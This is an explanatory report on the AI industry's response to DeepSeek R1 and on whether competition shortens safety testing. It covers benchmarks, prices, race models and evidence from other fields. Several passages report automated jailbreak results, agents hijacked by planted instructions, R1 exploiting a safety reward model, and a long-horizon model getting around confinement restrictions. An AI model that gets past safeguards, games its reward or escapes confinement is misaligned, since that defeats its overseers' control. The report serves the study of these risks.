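# How leading AI developers responded to DeepSeek R1, and whether such responses shorten safety testing

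## DeepSeek R1 and the market's reaction in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek, an affiliate of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the large language model DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It has open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. On mathematics and science tests, R1 scored close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for it. A week after the release, shares in the companies that make AI chips fell steeply. Leading American developers responded with new models, lower prices, free access and public argument.

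OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the incumbents, the developers that already led the market. DeepSeek was the entrant, a company whose product surprises incumbents on price, quality or openness. Industry observers disagree about whether such a surprise leads incumbents to shorten safety testing, the pre-release checks for dangerous abilities, misuse and unwanted behaviour.

### What R1 could do

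DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a piece of text, often a short word or part of one), which reduces the computation needed to run it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek first trained V3's base version by reinforcement learning alone, producing a prototype called R1-Zero. The model made 16 attempts at each question, a program checked each attempt against a known answer or a set of test cases, and training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. During this training, the share of problems it solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the researchers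 added a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning and a round of ordinary supervised training.

DeepSeek's comparison with the December 2024 version of o1 came out like this (all figures are percentages):

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
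| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics but trailed it slightly on science and badly on factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because OpenAI's service is difficult to access from mainland China. DeepSeek also concedes that its filter for removing test questions from the training data misses paraphrases, so R1's scores on tests published before 2024 may be too high. But R1 also ranked level with o1 on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where users vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, after the site corrected for style, the two shared first place with a Google model.

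### Prices

The price gap was far wider than any gap in the scores. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the API prices at the time, which software developers paid to use a model through its maker's servers. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million tokens written for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, the earlier version of o1, or about 27 times as much for both. Even the general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o ($2.50 and $10) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3 and $15), cost four to seven times as much as R1.

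R1's open weights made its low price harder for incumbents to wait out. Any company with rented chips could serve the model, so DeepSeek could not later have raised the price by much.

Price per token is only a rough guide to what a task costs, because reasoning models use very different numbers of tokens to reach an answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, measured cost per task in September 2025 and found that one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. That model did not exist in January 2025, so the finding doesn't apply to the price gap that incumbents faced when R1 came out.

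### The cost claims and the doubts about them

Both of the figures that circulate for R1's training cost come from DeepSeek. The larger, $5.576 million, is for training V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and explicitly excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The smaller, $294,000, is for the step from V3 to R1, which took 147,000 chip hours at the same rent, including 101,000 for R1-Zero. It omits the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with different chips. Neither figure includes salaries or the purchase of a cluster.

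Investors in January 2025 had the $5.6 million figure, because the $294,000 figure appeared only later, in a peer-reviewed account. Many people attached the $5.6 million to R1 and then made a misleading comparison. The networking company Cisco, for instance, wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 for about $6 million, "a mere fraction of the billions spent by companies like OpenAI", which compares one training run with a whole company's spending. Comparing it with other single runs is fairer, and DeepSeek's claim is still striking by that standard, in both dollars and chip hours. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip hours, eleven times V3's total, and on better chips.

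*Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some people, whom it doesn't name, doubted that the numbers were true at all. Taboga stresses that DeepSeek itself reported most of the efficiency that markets reacted to, and that later analyses questioned it. In DeepSeek's favour, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) finds that standard scaling formulas predict about 2.5 million chip hours for a model of V3's size, close to the 2.8 million reported. The same calculation gives a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. But it relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the model's size, and it can't reveal abandoned runs or how many chips the company owned.

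The stronger objection is to what people took the figure to mean. A final run at $5.6 million does not imply that a newcomer could build R1 for that amount, because the newcomer would also have to pay for the research that led to the recipe. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have been short of money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that the problem had always been the ban on shipments of advanced chips. V3 may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, at no charge to DeepSeek. DeepSeek reports that the web pages on which it trained V3 contained many answers written by those models, although it denies having added such text on purpose in the last phase of that training.

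### The fall of 24 to 27 January

Share prices barely moved when R1 was released. According to Taboga, they moved mainly between the close of trading on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had become popular and the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Over that trading day, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17.0% of its value and the SOX index of semiconductor companies lost 9.1%. The broad market fell much less, with the S&P 500 down 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 down 3.0%.

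The usual explanation is that investors concluded from the cost claim that forecasts of chip sales were too high, since a developer could apparently train and serve a model of o1's class for so little. The spread of losses fits this explanation reasonably well. Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, but Amazon gained 0.2% and Meta 1.9%, and cheaper AI is not obviously bad news for companies that spend billions on chips. The timing fits less well. The V3 report had been public for a month and R1 for a week, so attention to DeepSeek seems to have mattered at least as much as new information about it.

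Taboga does not separate R1's effect from other causes of the fall. The window was during earnings season, when companies publish results and share prices move for many other reasons. He also does not treat the fall as an upper limit on R1's effect, because other news could have either added to the fall or offset part of that effect. Earnings season alone seems unlikely to explain a loss so concentrated in chipmakers, but the exact share due to DeepSeek is unknown.

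If investors expected demand for chips to weaken, they were wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. The fall in share prices also provides little evidence about the incumbents most exposed to R1, since OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 arrived in July 2026, the heaviest losses were instead among rival Chinese developers. The pressure on American developers is clearer from prices, since R1 offered o1's level of performance in mathematics for about a twenty-seventh of o1-preview's price.

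### Was the entrant also less cautious?

If R1 was cheap partly because DeepSeek had skimped on safeguards, incumbents that wanted to keep up had a reason to skimp too. Several groups have tested R1's safeguards, and their results depend heavily on which version they tested and what they compared it with.

Cisco researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, were the first to report test results, on Friday 31 January according to Fortune (2025). They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automated program then jailbroke the models, meaning it rewrote the requests to get round each model's safeguards. The researchers ran every model at its most predictable setting, and people checked the program's judgements of whether the attacks had succeeded. The attacks succeeded against R1 on all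 50 prompts. The trade publications SecurityWeek and Capacity give success rates of 26% against o1 and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, respectively. Rates for the other models, which ITPro lists as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, ranged up to 96%.

A 96% success rate on 50 prompts means 48 successful attacks, so at least one well-known American model did about as badly as R1. Cisco also sells a product that protects AI systems against such attacks. Still, the test shows that R1 was much easier to misuse than o1 or Claude, its competitors on quality.

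Cisco's researchers suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. Their test couldn't establish that, but DeepSeek's later figures give the idea some support. DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage, because longer training with it had led the model to exploit it. DeepSeek then ran HarmBench and 1,120 of its own questions in Chinese and English on R1 and several rivals. In the table, a higher HarmBench score is safer, and the other columns give the share of answers to DeepSeek's own questions that were unsafe or were refusals.

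| Model | HarmBench score | Unsafe | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3, weights alone | 67.0 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| R1, weights alone | 35.0 | 25.2 | 5.6 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 89.3 | 8.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.7 | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 9.0 | 50.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 10.7 | 3.6 |

R1 does worse than V3, which was built from the same base model, on both safety measures. Part of the difference comes from R1's visible reasoning. When DeepSeek graded only the final answer, R1's HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0. DeepSeek attributes much of the remaining weakness to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which are far from the most serious kind of failure.

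The filter makes the biggest difference. On its own service, DeepSeek checks each conversation against a list of risky keywords and has V3 review the ones it flags. With this filter, R1 looks about as safe as o1. But the filter is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the version in the second row of the table, and DeepSeek can only recommend that they build their own filter. DeepSeek's researchers also acknowledge that further training by users could remove the protection the weights do have.

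DeepSeek ran these tests itself and used an OpenAI model to grade the answers to its own questions. It measured several of the published comparison scores in April 2025, three months after releasing R1. The results are therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek checked before the release.

NIST, the US standards agency, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025. It compares R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks.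 These figures are for the update, not the January model, but CAISI calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

The gap may be overstated for several reasons. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, and therefore without the filter, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the evaluators must have used those models through the companies' own services, with whatever protections the companies apply. All the American models were also newer than R1. The press release opens with the Commerce Secretary declaring that American AI "dominates", and CAISI itself cautions, according to MeriTalk, that its measurements have known methodological limitations. Still, 94% against 8% is a very large difference, and it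 is consistent with Cisco's result and DeepSeek's own figures for the weights without the filter. R1 was cheaper than the best American models, but it also had weaker safeguards, at least in the form that anyone could download.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the day Cisco published its test. Incumbents could match DeepSeek's prices, speed, openness or lower caution, or keep their existing prices, schedules and safeguards. This report examines what they did and whether their testers got less time with new models as a result.

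## The view that a cheap rival shortens safety testing

R1 was cheap, close to o1 in quality and easy to misuse. Some former OpenAI employees and some outside researchers think that a rival like this leads incumbents to test their models less. Much of the testing happens after training and before release, when the finished model earns nothing. Each week of delay costs the developer more once customers have a good, cheap alternative, and testing is easier to shorten than training.

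Outside testers are in a poor position to resist shorter testing. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), third parties could still test models before release only if the companies volunteered access. One interviewee said testers get little time with a model before its release because they depend on the companies and have to stay on good terms with them.

### Who holds this view

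Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches at OpenAI, announced his departure on 27 January 2025, the day chipmakers' shares fell. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him describing AI developers as stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". Even if one company wanted to develop AI responsibly, he wrote, others could "cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", and this pushed everyone to speed up. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would move up some releases in response to DeepSeek, as one would expect from Adler's argument.

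Adler's account is weak evidence of R1's own effect, though. He left OpenAI late in 2024, before R1 came out, and the passages that Nolan quotes don't mention DeepSeek. Other former staff had complained earlier. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told Fortune that August that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. If safety was already losing priority in 2024, R1 can at most have made an existing problem worse.

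Kokotajlo has kept making the argument since. In GZERO Media's *An OpenAI insider warns of the reckless race to AI dominance*, he worries that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus on beating each other and neglect safeguards and oversight. Both companies are incumbents, so his argument doesn't depend on a Chinese entrant. But in AI 2027, the scenario he helped write, competition between the United States and China speeds up development until people lose control of it.

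Some of the warnings that followed R1 were about that national contest. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who led the first International AI Safety Report, warned in early February 2025 that investing in computing power without oversight was dangerous. Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, presents the warning as a response to a race triggered by the panic over DeepSeek. The journalist Casey Newton linked the race to safety most directly, arguing in Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek* that the more people believed in an existential race with China, "the less safely" AI would be built. He added that American companies had at least tried to outline methods for building powerful AI safely, whereas DeepSeek had said nothing on the subject.

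The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described o3-mini in its newsletter as OpenAI's response to R1. It noted that three days after releasing o3-mini, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card (the developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards). The Center considered this an apparent breach of OpenAI's voluntary commitments. But the missing system card is poor evidence that OpenAI skipped tests, because it could have run them without publishing the results.

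### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had put a similar worry into mathematics more than a decade before R1. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and being careful slows a team down. The model has these parts:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
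- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The number e measures the teams' enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which makes little difference if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but almost always decides the race if they range from 0 to 0.1.

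Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the equilibrium depends on Δ, the best team's lead in capability over the runner-up. The leader wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

The formula comes from the runner-up's choice. Suppose the leader picks safety level s. The runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, which would give it a working AI with a probability of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader is better only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

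### When the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2

Suppose an incumbent has a capability of 0.9, an entrant has 0.3, and enmity is 1. The lead is 0.6, so the incumbent chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.3. The entrant could reach that score only by abandoning safety entirely, and its AI would then be certain to cause a disaster, so it has no reason to try. The incumbent wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

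Now the entrant's capability improves to 0.7 and the incumbent's lead falls to 0.2. If the incumbent keeps its safety level at 0.6, the entrant can win with any safety level below 0.4. It might choose 0.39, because a 39% chance of success is better than getting nothing if the incumbent succeeds. The incumbent can get back in front by lowering its safety to 0.58, the entrant can respond with 0.37, and the two keep cutting until the entrant's safety reaches zero. The entrant then scores 0.7, which the incumbent can match only at a safety level of 0.2. The chance of disaster has doubled to 80%, although the incumbent is as capable as before.

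How bad this is depends heavily on enmity. The table applies the formula to the same two leads and gives the chance of disaster.

| Enmity | Lead of 0.6 | Lead of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure capability or enmity on these scales. The useful result is that a smaller lead never makes the race safer and can make a safe race dangerous, though it does no harm if the teams don't much mind losing.

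### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know even that. Armstrong and colleagues thought the second case was close to the truth for AI in 2013. The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, with enmity at 1 and μ at 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
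| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. A small cut in safety changes the result only if a rival is very slightly ahead, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely, but it adds risk every time the team wins. With two teams and μ at 2, cutting safety isn't worthwhile, so both teams are completely safe.

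A team that knows its own capability, x, takes more risk when it is weak. Its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and a team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9. The most capable team still wins, so the risk of disaster is high only if every team is weak.

When every team's capability is public, the danger comes instead from the top two teams being nearly level. Even if both are excellent, they will take almost no precautions, since each knows that the other could overtake it by cutting precautions slightly. As μ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the best two are close, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case when skill matters a lot. But Armstrong and colleagues find that when both μ and enmity are low, it can be safer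 for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Incumbents could download R1's weights, run their own tests and read how DeepSeek had trained it, so they no longer had to guess how close DeepSeek was. In the table, moving from private to public knowledge adds only three to eight percentage points of risk, much less than the 40 points that the smaller lead added in the earlier example. The effect also depends on what the incumbents learn. If R1 had been poor, the same openness would have reassured them, and in the model a leader who knows it is far ahead can be careful.

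### How well R1's arrival fits the model

R1's release largely fits the conditions that make a race dangerous in the model. The lead shrank, at least in mathematics, everyone could see this, and the race gained a serious competitor. Adding a third team raises the risk in every row of the table above.

Enmity probably rose too, at least between the two countries. Newton's remark corresponds to enmity in the model, because people who think that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe will accept more risk to prevent one. As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) similarly argue from R1 itself that the rational American response was international collaboration.

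The assumption of a single winner fits the market for AI models badly. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all kept selling models after January 2025, and a company that fell behind for a few months lost some customers and prestige. The stakes were closer to an enmity of 0.2 than of 1, and at 0.2 even the smaller lead in the example was enough for complete safety. But Adler and Kokotajlo are thinking of a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), which might have only one winner. Much of the disagreement over R1 is about whether executives saw o3-mini as one product among many or as a step in that race.

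Assuming a single winner also makes the model too optimistic in one respect, because it counts only the winner's safety level. In reality, the public gets the runner-up's AI model as well. R1's weak safeguards mattered even though R1 didn't beat o1 overall.

Armstrong and colleagues also model the race as one choice of safety level with one result, but AI companies release new models every few months. A company that cuts its testing in February can restore it in May, and one that releases an embarrassing model can lose customers to its rivals. However, if each new entrant leads to a small cut that nobody reverses, the cuts add up to something like the step-by-step decline in the example.

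The most doubtful assumption is that safety work only slows developers down. A reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, objected in the comments that AI systems need some safety to work in the real world. This is surely right about some kinds of safety. A business that wants an AI agent to read its email will want one that ignores instructions planted by strangers, so a developer can win customers by providing that protection. Few customers, however, will pay more because a company has checked whether its model could help make a virus more transmissible. OpenAI had committed to making such checks on customised versions of its models but had made them only to a limited extent, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report reproduced in Goldbach (2025). Commercial pressure therefore seems most likely to shorten the tests for rare and severe harms.

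Anthropic often argues that competition can raise standards, because a company that adopts a good safety practice pushes others to copy it. Adler doesn't deny that this happens, but he thinks it is too slow. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, he points out that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. By that measure, companies replace their models faster than good practices spread.

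The model also does not specify how much time a company gains by skipping tests. If testing takes a few weeks and the company leads its rival by many months, skipping tests changes little, which corresponds to a high μ and a low risk. The pressure to skip tests is greatest when the lead is about as long as the testing. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first offered o1-preview, so the lead in reasoning models was no longer very long compared with a thorough round of tests.

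### Evidence from structural biology and drug review

Other fields offer better data than AI on whether haste lowers quality. The best study concerns structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Scientists get more credit for publishing a structure first, and the archive records objective measures of the quality of each team's work. One measure, which researchers can't manipulate, is resolution, the fineness of detail in the experimental data.

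Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether the protein structures that scientists competed hardest to solve were also the lowest in quality. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only facts available before work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

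Hill and Stein tested whether the pattern arises because important proteins are harder to work on. Controlling for complexity barely changed the results. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose scientists receive federal money to deposit a wide variety of structures and care less about being first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the pattern, it should be just as strong in these groups, but it was weaker. This suggests that competition causes a good part of the loss in quality, though perhaps not all of the 0.7.

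Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive reported working faster and running fewer quality checks. This is the result closest to safety testing because it includes a reduction in checking. However, what people report in a survey may differ from what they do in a laboratory.

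This haste occurred in a field where losing a race does limited harm. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams whose rivals beat them to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and concluded that these races are not winner-take-all. The view that a rival shortens testing could therefore be right even if the model's assumption of a single winner is wrong, because moderate rewards for being first seem to be enough to make people hurry.

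Later teams in structural biology redid many of the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at about $120,000 for each new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. An AI company can also correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

The evidence from drug review is weaker but more directly about safety. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and promised quick decisions in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new-drug applications within ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, and the fees covered about half of its spending on reviews. In March 2008 Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported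 in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

The FDA replied that the study contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted this, corrected the data, added more recent cases and found that the pattern remained. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the revised figures for 1993 to 2005. 15% of the 88 drugs approved on deadline later received the most serious kind of warning label or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226. When the revised figures came out that July, the FDA said it hadn't yet had a chance to review them.

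Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs against 11, so the finding depends on few cases, although chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap. A more serious problem is that reviewers may take longest over the drugs that worry them. Those drugs would then tend both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later, even if the deadline did no harm. The percentages alone can't distinguish this explanation from Carpenter's. The FDA was also hurrying to keep a promise, not to beat a rival, so the study is evidence about the effects of haste but not about whether competition causes it.

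### A minimum testing period

In April 2025, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to propose a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced AI models, under the line "When rushing wins, we all lose." The FDA's deadline, by contrast, set a maximum time for review.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include such a rule in their model, but it is easy to add one to the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1. If no team may go below a safety level of 0.5, the entrant's best possible score is 0.2, and the incumbent can match it at a safety level of 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. The incumbent ends up well above the minimum because the entrant can no longer drop every precaution.

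The result changes if the rule covers only the incumbent, as might happen with an American law and a Chinese entrant. The incumbent can then score at most 0.4, and the entrant can win with any safety level below 0.3. The chance of disaster is a little over 70%, barely lower than with no rule. The incumbent also loses the race, so it has a strong reason to oppose the law. Adler later discusses international rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, along with audits that developers would have to undergo before training a superintelligent model.

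## The view that the response cost little safety

Adler's minimum testing period would have changed little if incumbents were already testing their models for long enough when R1 came out. Several arguments support the idea that they were, or that a faster release did no harm. Most of these arguments come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which benefit if people accept them. Neither company was writing about DeepSeek in particular, so the arguments could be right and still not apply to the response to R1.

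### Models already waiting for release

An incumbent can respond to a rival within days only if it already has a model nearly ready. OpenAI can't have started and finished o3-mini in the eleven days between R1's release and o3-mini's. If OpenAI had also finished the safety tests, R1 could have changed the release date without changing anything else.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 December, needs six weeks to test it, and plans to launch in March. Testing ends on 12 January. A rival's surprise launch on 20 January leads the company to launch on 31 January instead, and the model still gets its six weeks of testing. If training had finished on 1 January, testing would have ended on 12 February, and a launch on 31 January would have cut it by nearly two weeks. In both cases, outsiders would see a launch eleven days after the rival's.

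Taboga mentions speculation by some commentators that American companies keep trained models ready to release when a competitor advances. He considers Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 consistent with such a strategy, but adds that no public evidence confirms it. Even if companies do keep trained models in reserve, this supports the view that the response cost little safety only if those models have also been tested.

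Companies have held models back for other reasons. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Rivals' progress did affect the eventual release date. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic began deploying Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

A more recent example is Mythos, a large Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. In April 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #162* that leaks had shown Anthropic was "sitting on" it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. A Chinese account of his post, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026), says Anthropic had trained a model of this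 class by February and released it publicly in June, when its safeguards were ready. Until then, only a few partners could use it, to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

Mythos is poor support for the argument, though, because Anthropic delayed the release to work on safeguards, and releasing it in April to answer a rival would have skipped that work. The delay also gave partners a head start on repairing their software, and an earlier release would have left them less time even if Anthropic had finished every test in February.

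Known cases like this are rare. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi called Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely, although the first Claude seems to be another. A company might also hold a model back because it lacks the computing power to serve it. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raises this possibility about Mythos. That would suit the argument well, since testers can keep working while the company waits for chips.

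Not every incumbent had a reasoning model ready in January 2025. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* describes a reported panic at Meta, where executives feared Llama 4, then in development, would perform worse than DeepSeek's model. Meta rushed to add reasoning to Llama 4 and launched it incomplete months later. The argument is much more plausible for OpenAI, which had offered o1-preview since September 2024.

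Settling the matter would require knowing when training ended, when the planned tests ended and when the company moved the launch. If testers were still at work when the company brought the launch forward, the argument fails. Outsiders rarely see these dates. A sceptical blogger makes a similar complaint in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* about a later delay at Anthropic, whose own documents are the only source for both the original plan and the delay. He still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company also mentioned the delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI, then unlisted, made no comparable filing about o3-mini.

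The reserve of unreleased models may grow. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then have more unreleased models when the next new competitor appeared, and it would matter even more whether they had finished testing them.

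### Tests that take less time

Testing can also get shorter because it gets more efficient. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes running evaluations throughout training and deployment and expanding them as models improve. A company that works this way has many results before training ends, so the time between the end of training and release understates how much testing it did.

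Automation works best when the questions are fixed and a program can grade the answers. HarmBench is a test of this kind, and Cisco's program for jailbreaking R1 automated the attacks as well. A developer can also give a model a practice network to break into and have a program check whether it succeeded. Developers can rerun these tests after every change to the model, overnight if they have enough computers.

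Automated testing can be much better at finding rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, while a test of 100,000 prompts would find it about ten times. No team of people could write and grade 100,000 conversations in a few weeks, so the automated test is both faster and more thorough.

This calculation assumes that the prompts resemble what users will do. If none of them creates the situation in which the model fails, adding more like them won't help. That is the main reason for expert probing, in which, for example, a virologist or a security researcher questions the model for hours, follows up on its partial answers and judges whether its advice would work in practice. Programs can imitate some of this, but the expert's judgement is hard to replace. Trials that compare how well people do a dangerous task with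 and without the model's help are slow because people have to do the task.

Tests for hidden abilities are also slow. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous may still be able to. To find out, testers train a copy of the model to comply, often with extra examples of the dangerous task, and then measure what the copy can do. Programs can run the final measurement, but skilled people have to collect the examples, run the training and, if the copy does badly, work out whether the model lacks the ability or the training was poor. This takes several attempts. OpenAI writes that a developer planning to share a model's weights should consider how a malicious party could modify it, including by further training. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had made only limited use of such tests.

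OpenAI has since published evidence that automated tests aren't sufficient. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it sometimes got around restrictions meant to confine it, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews its whole course of work instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

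Automation did help there, since the new tests can run again on every later model, but people had to see the failures before anyone could write the tests. A shorter testing period would not reduce safety only if automation took over just the work that programs do well and left the experts as much time as before. A release with more automated scores but fewer hours of expert probing, or no test on a copy of the model trained to comply, would be evidence against the argument.

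### Learning from real use

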